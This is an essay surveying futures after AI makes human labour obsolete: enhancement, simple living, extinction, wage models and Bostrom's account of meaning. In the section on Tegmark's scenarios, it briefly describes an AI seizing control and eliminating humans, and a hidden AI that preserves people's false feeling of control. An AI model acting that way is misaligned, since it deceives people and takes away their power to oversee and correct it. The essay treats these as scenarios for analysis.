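# Long-run human futures after AI makes human labour obsolete: enhancement, simple living and extinction compared

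## The question and the three families of answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do nearly every task better and more cheaply than people can. The world would then no longer depend on human work, and humanity would have to decide what to do or what to become. Writers have proposed answers since the 1860s, and most belong to one of three families. People might enhance themselves to keep up with the machines or merge with them. They might choose a simpler life, with less technology than they could have. Or the human species might end, with or without machines to carry on after it. Lists of the possibilities often include a fourth outcome, in which people stay much as they are and live comfortably under machines they do not control.

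### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human. A single AGI system could work competently as both an accountant and a chemist. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would outperform the best lawyers at law, the best engineers at engineering, and so on across the professions. A chess program that beats every human is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. Both definitions cover only mental work, so a world in which machines do nearly everything would also need capable robots.

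Enhancement means raising human capacities beyond the normal range by biological, neural or digital means. A brain implant that let its owner recall every page she had read would count as enhancement, but spectacles that restore ordinary eyesight do not. Enough enhancement produces a posthuman, a being that is descended from or continuous with humans but has capacities far beyond the present human maximum. One proposed route is the upload, a working software copy of a particular human brain. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, describe the wider class of digital people, simulated people in a virtual environment who could plausibly be as conscious as anyone alive today and could do most of what humans do. They leave open whether a world with digital people would be better or worse than the present one.

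Voluntary simplification means choosing to live with less technology and consumption than is available. A couple who cook, mend and dig by hand count as simplifying only if they could afford household robots. An enclave is a community that simplifies while living inside or beside a technologically advanced world, as the Amish do in North America. Reversion is a whole civilisation giving up advanced technology, so that no superintelligence exists. An enclave needs only its neighbours' tolerance, whereas reversion needs everyone's continuing cooperation.

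Extinction is the end of the human species, with or without successors. A pandemic that killed everyone would be one example. Replacement is extinction in which AI systems carry on civilisation, including research and building. In disempowerment, humans survive but permanently lose the ability to shape their future. People would be disempowered, for example, if a superintelligence kept them in a reserve that they could never vote or bargain their way out of, even if they were well cared for.

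That last definition depends largely on the word "permanently". Clarke and Whittlestone list lock-in as one way AI could affect the far future, which for them starts about a century after a decision. Lock-in means that a state of affairs becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time. Their example is a totalitarian regime that AI makes robust enough to persist.

### The answers before Tegmark

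The English writer Samuel Butler set out most of these ideas in June 1863, in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. He argued that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants ever had, because human use selected among machines much as nature selects among species. People were therefore making their own successors and would in time be the inferior race. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better tame than wild. Butler expected machines to treat people well because each would need the other. Machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build more of them, and people treat useful animals well. He nevertheless went on to call for the destruction of every machine.

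The letter is at least half a joke, but its argument for kindness has an important weakness, because it holds only while machines need people. Butler saw this, since he wrote that machines would depend on people until they could reproduce without help. Once machines do everything better and more cheaply than people, that protection is gone, and good treatment has to depend on something else, such as the goals that designers gave the machines.

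Two years later, in the same newspaper, Butler took the other side. He now wrote that machines were extra limbs, and that a man with an umbrella, a watch and a pocket-book for a memory had added to his body. This is an early version of the idea of enhancement, and it already includes a lasting worry about it, that limbs cost money and so the rich and the poor become differently organised creatures. In the novel *Erewhon* (Butler, 1872), he restates the case against machines as a treatise by a fictional author, who fears the speed at which machines change rather than any existing machine, and wants to stop them while people still can. His countrymen take the advice and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, and civil war over the question reportedly halves the population.

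The designer and socialist William Morris gave a more inviting picture of simple living in *News from Nowhere* (1890). Its narrator wakes in a future England without private property or big cities, where people take pleasure in their work. Morris was answering Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a rival utopia in which machines have reduced the need to work. The two men disagreed about whether a good future has less labour or better labour, and people who worry about AI still disagree about this.

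The economist John Maynard Keynes was closer to Bellamy. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which implies growth of roughly 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He argued that people would then lose interest in earning more because absolute needs, which they feel whatever their neighbours have, can be satisfied. He admitted that relative needs, which people feel only because meeting them puts them above their neighbours, may never be satisfied. He thought a fifteen-hour week would be enough to satisfy the inherited urge to work, and that humanity would then face its "permanent problem" of how to live well at leisure. He regarded the prospect with some dread because the idle rich of his day had mostly failed at it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later examined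 an extreme version of this problem in *Deep Utopia*.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), welcomed the succession that Butler had mocked and feared. He saw intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and thought people might join them by moving their minds from brain to computer. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was alarmed by a similar prospect. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species, and he urged researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Moravec and Joy disagreed more about whether it would be a loss for machines to succeed humans than about what machines might do.

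### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark brought many of these ideas together in twelve possible aftermaths of advanced AI. The table follows the summaries in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The last column, added for this report, sorts his scenarios into the three families and marks those that don't fit neatly.

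| Scenario | What happens | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Enhancement, for some |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads coexist without property, on a guaranteed income | Enhancement, for some |
| Reversion | Society returns to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish | Simple living |
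| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humans | Extinction |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | Extinction (replacement) |
| Self-destruction | Humans kill themselves off by other means before superintelligence exists | Extinction (no successors) |
| Benevolent dictator | AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | None: dependence |
| Protector god | A hidden AI maximises happiness and preserves people's feeling of control | None: dependence |
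| Zookeeper | AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | None: dependence without comfort |
| Gatekeeper | AI blocks any rival superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can | None: dependence on one point |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it produces, for good or ill | None: humans rule |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans certain AI research | None: humans rule |

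Half of the twelve scenarios fit the three families, some of them only loosely. In the two utopias, enhanced and unenhanced people live side by side, so both describe coexistence more than enhancement. Reversion prevents superintelligence from ever being reached, which makes it an odd answer to the question of how to live once machines have overtaken us. None of the twelve is about a community that chooses a simple life inside an advanced world, although some leave room for one. For example, the book's benevolent dictator divides the Earth into sectors with their own laws, and would presumably allow a sector of farmers and craftsmen.

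Descendants is harder to classify. By the definition above it is extinction, because no humans remain. *60+ Possible Futures*, a later list from an online forum, partly inspired by Tegmark's scenarios, has a nearly identical entry in which improved artificial versions of people gradually replace the originals. But it lists this entry under futures in which "we survive" as very different humans. The two classifications differ over whether the heirs count as us, not over what happens.

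Among the scenarios that fit no family, Enslaved god and 1984 leave humans in charge, which raises the old question of which humans hold power. In Benevolent dictator and Protector god, unenhanced people live in plenty, but an AI they could not overrule either makes the important decisions or could make them whenever it chose. This comfortable dependence is close to what Butler expected for the tame descendants of Victorian man.

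People who live comfortably in dependence on an AI are still disempowered if they cannot end the arrangement. If the AI would hand power back on request, they have delegated their future and can still reclaim it. In Tegmark's protector god scenario, people feel in control and many doubt that the AI exists, but they still count as disempowered because the definition used here depends on what people can do, not how they feel. Even the contented subjects of Tegmark's benevolent dictator have complaints. Some resent the surveillance, some want more children than the rules allow, and others find their lives hollow.

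This fourth outcome is worth keeping in view for two reasons. People would not have to alter their brains, give up their machines or die, and a future that requires no hard choice may be the easiest one to slide into. It is also common in other lists. Of the entries in *60+ Possible Futures* that involve AGI, 8 end with humanity dead, 11 with very different humans, and 23 with humans who survive in a world that is "somewhat normal". Some of the 23 do not involve dependence, because the AI leaves or humans vote on everything it does, but others include a protector AI, an invisible AI, a fatherly AI and a "human retirement" in which machines take over the economy and people live at leisure. The counts reflect what one compiler imagined and are not evidence of how likely any of these futures is.

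### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a description of a possible future that people use to test choices. They suppose the world has gone that way and ask whether a decision they face now would still look sensible. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, usually by some date or with some probability, and events can show it to be wrong. Tegmark's twelve futures are scenarios. He asked readers which they would prefer and endorsed none in particular.

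Keynes, by contrast, forecast a fifteen-hour week within a hundred years, provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population. The hundred years are nearly up, and the fifteen-hour week has not come. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to distribution, because working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and most of the productivity gains after that went to the well-off. Keynes's conditions also failed, since the century brought a world war and a much larger population, but on this account the problem was who received the gains, which his conditions did not mention. The essay has aged better as a scenario, because its question of what people would do with their days if they no longer had to earn a living does not depend on the date.

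Scenarios can be used to test a choice, such as whether to pass a law that gives every citizen a permanent share of the income from machines. In the libertarian utopia, the law would protect people who own nothing. Under the benevolent dictator, it would hold for as long as the AI agreed to it. Under the conquerors, it would be worthless because nobody would be left to collect the income. These conclusions don't depend on how probable each scenario is. But deciding how much effort to put into the law, compared with preventing conquerors from arising, requires probabilities that can't be derived from the scenarios.

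*60+ Possible Futures* is meant both as a menu of futures to aim for and as a prompt for readers to estimate the probability of each. The second use is riskier. The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, or even possible, and every added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. Lists also encourage readers to pick a single future. One commenter on the forum instead expected a blend, with people enhanced to different degrees living alongside some who had fallen behind, some who existed only in simulation and some who were idle in paradise.

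## What it means for human labour to become obsolete

People who argue about whether AI will make human labour obsolete often mean different things by it. At least three conditions go by that name:

- **Technical obsolescence:** machines can do a task at least as well as a person, at some price.
- **Labour obsolescence:** human work no longer earns a living wage, because machines do it better and more cheaply.
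- **The post-instrumental condition:** human effort serves no practical purpose at all, not even self-improvement.

Suppose a robot can build a table as well as a carpenter can, but costs $200 an hour to run. The carpenter charges $40 an hour, so she stays in business despite the technical obsolescence of her labour. If the robot's cost falls to $1 an hour, she can no longer earn a living by making tables. She may still have good reason to mend her own back door, because her tools are in the next room and no robot is available for several days.

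Parenting shows the gap between pay and usefulness more clearly. Machines might look after children so cheaply that no nanny could earn a living, but a father who puts his daughter to bed would still be useful if she settled better for him than for a machine. His effort would lose its practical purpose only if machine care served her equally well in every respect, and he would then face a problem of meaning, not income. The economic argument is mostly about whether people could still live on what they earn, which is the carpenter's problem.

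### Comparative advantage and the subsistence objection

People who expect humans always to find work usually cite comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by performing it, so even someone who is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post on economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, applies the idea to AI. In its example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power would produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would forgo $1,000 of value, so the human doctor keeps the work even though the AI is five times better at it. If AI made society rich enough, people might happily pay her $2,000.

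The writer Richard Hanania claims that there will always be work, even if machines do everything better and cheaper. Smith makes a weaker claim, which holds only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Computing power meets that condition because it is always finite and people do not run on it, but energy and land do not, because people need them too. If the owners of AI bid up the price of energy far enough, other people might be unable to afford food. When Smith reposted the essay, he presented it as a case for some legal limit on data centres.

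Horses are the standard cautionary example. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the city land and human care they needed became worth more in other uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, though far fewer, and that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

A more basic objection is that a job can survive while its wage falls below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that comparative advantage only shows that both sides gain from trade, and the gain may be too small to live on. Suppose a firm can rent computing for 50 cents that does an hour of bookkeeping as well as a person does. If the firm doesn't care who keeps its books, it will pay a person no more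 than 50 cents an hour. If the person takes twice as long, the limit is 25 cents an hour. At 50 cents, a sixty-hour week would bring in $30, less than the average American worker earned in one hour in November 2026 ($38.10), according to Dow Jones Newswires' *US-Wirtschaft baut Stellen ab* (2026).

The 50 cents already includes Smith's opportunity cost, because the owner of the computing rents it to whoever pays most. If engineering firms would pay $2,000 for it, the price would be $2,000 and the bookkeeper could charge nearly as much. So both sides accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about how much it will cost to rent the computing that replaces an hour of human work.

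Even 50 cents might be enough to live on if food and housing became equally cheap. Barnett doubts that they will in the long run, because some inputs to production are fixed in supply. He uses a standard production function, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, in which output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K and land W, and the exponents add up to one. AI that can replace any worker amounts to a huge increase in L. If land's exponent is 0.1, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, A would have to double to keep the wage from falling by half.

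Barnett thinks technology could outpace this effect for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When growth slows, wages will no longer have their old floor. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages below subsistence killed workers until labour became scarce enough for wages to recover. If machines can fill every job, wages can fall to the cost of running a machine. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within a century. These odds are guesses, because the production function doesn't determine when wages would fall.

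### Two models of full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all human work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and they are interchangeable with people on those tasks. Only people can do the tasks above the threshold. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

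Automation raises wages at first, because abundant machines take over more of the work and scarce workers concentrate on the rest. As the human-only tasks run out, workers crowd into the few that remain and their pay falls. Labour stays scarce only while the ratio of capital to labour is above Φ/(1 − Φ), where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, labour stops being scarce when machines can do 10/11, or about 91 per cent, of tasks. In Korinek and Suh's example with that ratio, the wage bill climbs until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards falls by about 85 per cent. Investment pushes wages up, since more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios.

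| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 per cent a year and never reaches zero | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
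| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of human tasks remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After full automation, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital. Wages stop falling, but labour's share of income approaches zero because capital keeps growing and the number of workers does not.

With the simulation's parameter values, the wage "collapses" to about 36 per cent of its starting level. That would cut average American pay from $38.10 an hour to just under $14, which is severe but still far above 50 cents. People lose their scarcity value in the simulation, but whether they could still live on their wages depends on prices, which it leaves out. The outlook is worse if production also needs a resource in fixed supply. When such a resource takes 10 per cent of income, labour loses its scarcity after 25 years even under business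 as usual. The outlook is better if machines also do research, because faster technological progress raises wages along with everything else.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that some finite amount of computing can replicate any kind of work and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if growth eventually stalls without it, as with producing energy and food, and supplementary if it can stay fixed while the economy grows, as with crafts and hospitality. Machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. Comparative advantage does not prevent this. If people kept one bottleneck to themselves, its output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and at some point it would become profitable to use computing there too. People may keep some supplementary work, but only while they do it more cheaply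 than machines would.

An hour of human work is then worth the computing it saves, as in the example of the bookkeeper's 50 cents. In Restrepo's basic model, the price of computing settles at a constant, so wages stop growing. Smith instead expects the opportunity cost of AI to rise without limit. His view fits better with the extension of the model in which AI also does science, because the price of computing and the wage then both rise with technology. Labour's share of income goes to zero in both versions.

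Computers may take a long time to match the combined computing capacity of human brains. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain, about 10²¹ for all the world's computers, and perhaps 10⁵⁴ for the computers of the far future. By these estimates, eight billion brains still have thousands to millions of times the capacity of today's computers, and computing capacity would have to double between 13 and 23 times to match them.

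Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A representative group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so the market must value their work at least that highly. Wages can fall in Korinek and Suh's model because it starts from a different baseline. In that model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy where machines do nothing. Workers today earn more than that because they work with machines that still require human labour, and full automation removes this premium. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing, where workers have no such premium to lose.

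His zone also needs land and energy, and the AI economy could outbid it for both. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if such resources are scarce. In that case, he claims only that the combined total of wages and income from land would still rise, so a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

### Work that people might keep anyway

The 50-cent argument assumes that buyers don't care who does the work, but some do. Chess programs beat every human, yet people still pay to watch humans play. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the first candidate for what will stay scarce is the "relational sector", roughly work where customers pay partly for the human relationship. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society chooses to keep human, such as those of priests and judges, and find that enough of them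 could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything.

Restrepo doubts that anyone would insist on a human therapist over a system that matches the best therapists in the world and is available at any hour, or would keep a sick child from a better doctor for the sake of the human touch. This is persuasive about medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. It is less persuasive about a chess match or a confession, where people come partly for the human being and extra computing cannot make up the difference. Korinek and Suh suggest that such jobs could still be threatened if a robot priest became impossible to tell from a human one. A preference for human performers also does not by itself create a living for billions of people, and chess supports only a small number of professionals.

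The law can also require that a human do certain jobs, such as judging, regardless of what buyers prefer. This protects wages for as long as the law lasts, but it reduces output by a growing amount. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth. Wages then rise exponentially instead of collapsing, and little output is lost at first. Eventually the economy gives up almost everything it could have produced, and a government could probably support workers more cheaply by allowing automation and taxing the proceeds.

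Smith's exception is scarce computing, but the scarcity looks temporary. He notes that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, which suggests that energy is not the only constraint on computing. But high returns attract investment. In Korinek and Suh's account of a sudden advance, returns on computing start far above those on other capital, then fall to the same level as investors build more. Scarce computing does make the transition gentler. In Restrepo's model, total wages rise smoothly if computing is in short supply, whereas if algorithms are, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay.

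### Who lives well without wages

If wages no longer cover the cost of living, people live on what they own and what others give them. Barnett stresses that his forecast concerns wages, and that people could live well without them on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Total income would be ample. If output per person rose tenfold and all of it went to the owners of capital, a 10 per cent levy on that income, shared equally, would give everybody as much as today's average output per head. It is less certain that people whose work nobody needs would have the political power to obtain such a levy.

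Without wages, people's income would depend on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are worth little without extra workers to use them, so accumulating capital used to lower its returns and raise wages. Robots that work without people would remove this check on inequality.

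Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Much of what poorer families own is housing, which contributes nothing to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel suggest that if all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for income might settle around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment for underused workers to operate. They conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially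 the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share of income would fall to zero only under very specific conditions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or the return on capital must stay high enough to attract new saving forever, however much capital already exists. He doubts the second because fast progress makes last year's machines obsolete, and investors need compensation for that loss. He treats a capital share of 30 to 40 per cent as normal and suggests it might rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop there. He also argues that, while labour still matters, a tax on capital would reduce investment and therefore wages, hurting the people it was supposed to help.

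Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel pass quickly over the transition, but a positive labour share is little comfort. In the version of Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed resource, capital stops growing and labour keeps a share of income, yet wages end lower than they would without that limit. Someone with no capital and a falling wage would be in trouble even if capital did not take all income. Albrecht's point about taxes is stronger, and it is largely about timing. A heavy capital tax could be costly to workers while they still depend on wages, but much less so once they earn little in wages.

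Restrepo mentions that the proceeds could be shared through a universal income or by treating computing as a public resource whose returns go to everyone. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a tax-funded basic income if capital owners come to receive all national income. A universal income depends on each new government's willingness to pay it. A share in the computing itself might be harder to take away, but only if property rights hold.

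### Where things stood in late 2026

By late 2026 AI could draft documents, write software and answer customers' questions, so human labour was already technically obsolete for many tasks. But AI was not yet reliable enough to take over whole occupations. In remarks that Hanania quotes, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed. He expected it to become reliable enough for accounting, legal work and telephone sales and support within a few years.

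The American jobs report of 4 December 2026 was weak, but it did not show that employers no longer needed workers. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* pointed to high interest rates and inflation as likely causes. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent. That rate can fall because people give up looking for work, but the share of working-age people in the labour force slipped only from 61.9 to 61.8 per cent. Average hourly pay rose 3.0 per cent from a year earlier, before allowing for inflation.

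One month of data from one country is limited evidence, and averages can hide problems in particular occupations. Still, nobody pays $38.10 for an hour of work that a machine could do for 50 cents, unless they want a human to do it or have not yet bought the machine. Good wages are weaker evidence of how far off obsolescence is, because in Korinek and Suh's example wages keep rising until machines can do about four-fifths of all tasks, and fall soon after.

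## Purpose and meaning when nothing needs doing

Even if governments shared out the income from machines well enough for everyone to live comfortably, people would still have to decide how to spend their days, and machines would have taken over much of what fills them now. How much people would lose depends on which parts of a good life require doing things that somebody needs.

### Pleasure, purpose, achievement and meaning

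Pleasure is experience that feels good, such as that of a warm bath or a harmless drug. Purpose is having a worthwhile goal that takes one's own effort over time. A woman who spends five years nursing her father at home has a great deal of purpose and perhaps little pleasure. Achievement is success at something difficult through one's own competence, roughly as the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines it in *Achievement* (2015). A student who proves a hard theorem, unaware that somebody published the proof in 1950, has achieved something even though nobody needed her proof. A chemist who spends twenty years trying and failing to develop a vaccine has a purpose throughout but never achieves it.

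The philosopher Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and a person can act on that attraction. She must love something worthy of love and actively engage with it. Wolf considers Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a rock uphill forever. If they drugged him into loving the task, he would feel fulfilled, but his life would still lack meaning because the task is worthless. Saving lives is worthwhile, but a doctor who cares nothing for the work wouldn't meet Wolf's conditions either.

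Machines mainly threaten the requirement of active engagement. If they cured every disease, a woman who cared about the sick could do nothing more about illness. But a cellist who loved Bach could still play his music, even if nobody needed her to. *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life* (2016), a commentary on a philosophy blog, raises a question that helps the cellist further. Perhaps she partly loves her own playing, and not only something outside herself, in which case a machine that plays better takes little from her.

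The usual test of whether pleasure is enough comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. Neuropsychologists offer to float you in a tank for life and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You would believe it was real. Nozick expects people to refuse, partly because they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. He says we sometimes want the experience only because we first want to do the action (quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine*).

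A Florida International University *Lecture Supplement* summarises two other machines that Nozick imagined. A transformation machine would turn people into the sort of person they wished to be, and a result machine would also produce the effects they wanted in the world. He thought people would still refuse to use them, because they want to live their own lives "in contact with reality". The result machine matters most here, since an AI that does everything better than people would be close to one. Someone who wanted to cure a disease would get the cure without having found it herself.

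These intuitions are less firm than Nozick supposed. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case, asking students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore come from attachment to the life one already has. The thought experiment still suggests that many people care about reality, but not that they would give up any amount of pleasure for it.

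### Bostrom's ladder

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and then asks what would be left to live for. Through a week of fictional lectures, he orders possible utopias so that each removes another reason for effort.

| Rung | What has changed | What people still need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Good government and culture | Institutions are fair and people treat each other well | Most of what they do now |
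| Post-scarcity | Goods are plentiful | Some work, and everything they do for themselves |
| Post-work | Nobody needs a job to live | Look after their bodies, minds and families |
| Post-instrumental | Machines do even those things better | Nothing, for practical purposes |
| Plastic | People can also reshape their own bodies and minds at will | Nothing, and they can choose what to want |

Abundance would not satisfy the relative needs that Keynes described. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht. But wanting more would not put them back to work, because their labour would no longer earn them anything.

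Bostrom considers the post-work problem fairly manageable. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's book, he calls it "shallow redundancy" and answers it with a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy hobbies, conversation, nature, sport and the arts. A man without a job could still be useful to himself and his family by getting fit, learning Greek and spending more time with his children.

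"Deep redundancy" would remove that usefulness too. People do most things for the sake of some result, and the argument is that mature technology would offer an effortless way to get nearly any result at least as well. Effort would then lose its practical point. Tiny robots could condition the man's muscles while he slept, and an AI could edit Greek into his brain. Even his children might be better off with a machine. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes a scenario from the book in which AI is the better parent. The blogger Daniel Smith gives the example of Bill Gates, who doesn't have to work but still has to brush his teeth. In a post-instrumental world, his teeth would be clean before he noticed they were dirty.

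The argument is convincing for tasks like brushing teeth, which nobody does for its own sake. It is weaker when how something is done is part of what people want, as when a daughter wants her father, not a machine, to put her to bed. Bostrom accepts such exceptions and later relies on them. It remains unclear whether there are enough of them to fill a life.

Hammerton expects many readers to regard all this as a low priority because the technology is so remote. Bostrom offers two reasons to think about it now. The first is that civilisation may soon have to choose what sort of future it wants. The second, which holds even if nobody ever builds the technology, is that extreme cases help people see what they value, much as a particle accelerator reveals what matter consists of.

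### Five defences against futility

Bostrom responds with what The Independent calls "five rings of defence". The *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes his solutions as a series for people with increasingly strict standards about what counts as cheating. Someone who thinks bliss on demand is cheating can move on to art, and someone who thinks art is too passive can move on to sport.

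The innermost defence is pleasure. *Book Review* imagines a walk in the woods at sunrise that combines the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity. Bostrom thinks people dismiss such pleasure too quickly because the versions they know, such as drugs, are squalid. He may be right that they would change their minds if they tried it. But pleasure alone does not restore contact with reality, and adding a feeling of deep significance would not help, because a drugged Sisyphus could have that feeling too.

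The next defence is what Bostrom calls texture of experience, meaning what a pleasure is about. An immortal reader with the taste of a great critic could spend centuries delighting in the beauty of the best books ever written. This answers part of Nozick's worry, because the books are real and she does understand them. But she is still only a spectator and changes nothing.

A person with no work to do can still take up autotelic activity, meaning activity done for its own sake. She might dance, wander through a city or sing in the bath, without trying to bring anything else about. If she stayed in bed, nothing would go wrong and no project would fall behind.

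People who have nothing they need to do can give themselves an artificial purpose. Bostrom's example is golf, in which players adopt the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes using only an inconvenient club. The restriction is part of the goal, so moving the ball in an easier way would not count as success. Similarly, people who climb Everest don't think a helicopter ride would achieve what they want. Such goals bring back difficulty and the chance of failure, which make achievement possible, but they don't bring back the sense that the task needed doing, because people invented the need themselves.

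In sociocultural entanglement, the outermost defence, people get purposes from other people's wishes and from shared traditions, so they can still be needed when they are no longer technically useful. Suppose Ben wants Ana to write his wedding speech herself. If she cares about his wishes, she has a task that no machine can do for her, because a machine's speech would not be what he asked for. The same is true of a handmade gift, a fast on Yom Kippur, or a promise to honour a grandmother's memory.

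The contrived versions are less convincing. *Book Review* imagines someone who pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has somebody to save, and finds this gimmicky. A footballer playing for a town that badly wants to win is a more natural case. But neither the climber nor the footballer makes the kind of difference a doctor does, and such purposes depend on somebody continuing to want them. In a plastic world, Ben could delete his wish as easily as Ana could fulfil it. He would need a reason to keep it, and Ana's need for something to do seems a rather weak one.

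Bostrom's best answer to this thinness is the idea of quiet values. He thinks pain, injustice and the daily struggle hide subtler reasons for action, much as the sun hides the stars, and that people would be right to give these reasons more weight once the urgent ones had gone. Examples include honouring ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. This is plausible for some people, as retired people do sometimes take up family history very seriously. But even if quiet values became the most important reasons left, they might still matter less than the ones they replaced.

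Philosophers also disagree about whether a life without useful effort can be meaningful. Hammerton reports that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed at the good in a way that produces value in the world, which redundant people could not do. Bostrom replies that virtuously loving and appreciating the good might be enough. He also suggests that great pleasure and beauty could compensate for any shortage of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh one kind of value against another. Without such an explanation, it is hard to know whether pleasure and beauty would compensate enough.

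### Games as a way of life

The philosopher Bernard Suits put much more weight on artificial purpose. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he rewrote Aesop's fable so that the grasshopper who plays all summer is its hero and would sooner die than work. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts, which a footrace illustrates:

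- **A goal that can be described without the game.** Runners try to cross a line before the others.
- **Permitted means.** They may run around the track.
- **Rules that forbid more efficient means.** They may not cut across the grass.
- **An attitude of accepting the rules because they make the activity possible.** A man who would gladly cut across if he could get away with it lacks this attitude.

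Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines meet every material need instantly and people have no psychological troubles left. Nobody there has a practical reason to do anything. Anything still worth doing must be an activity whose obstacles people want for their own sake, which makes it a game. Carpentry and science become games too. A man who builds a house by hand when he could have one instantly has chosen an unnecessary obstacle. So has a scientist who works on a question that a computer has already answered, much as a crossword solver chooses not to look at the solution.

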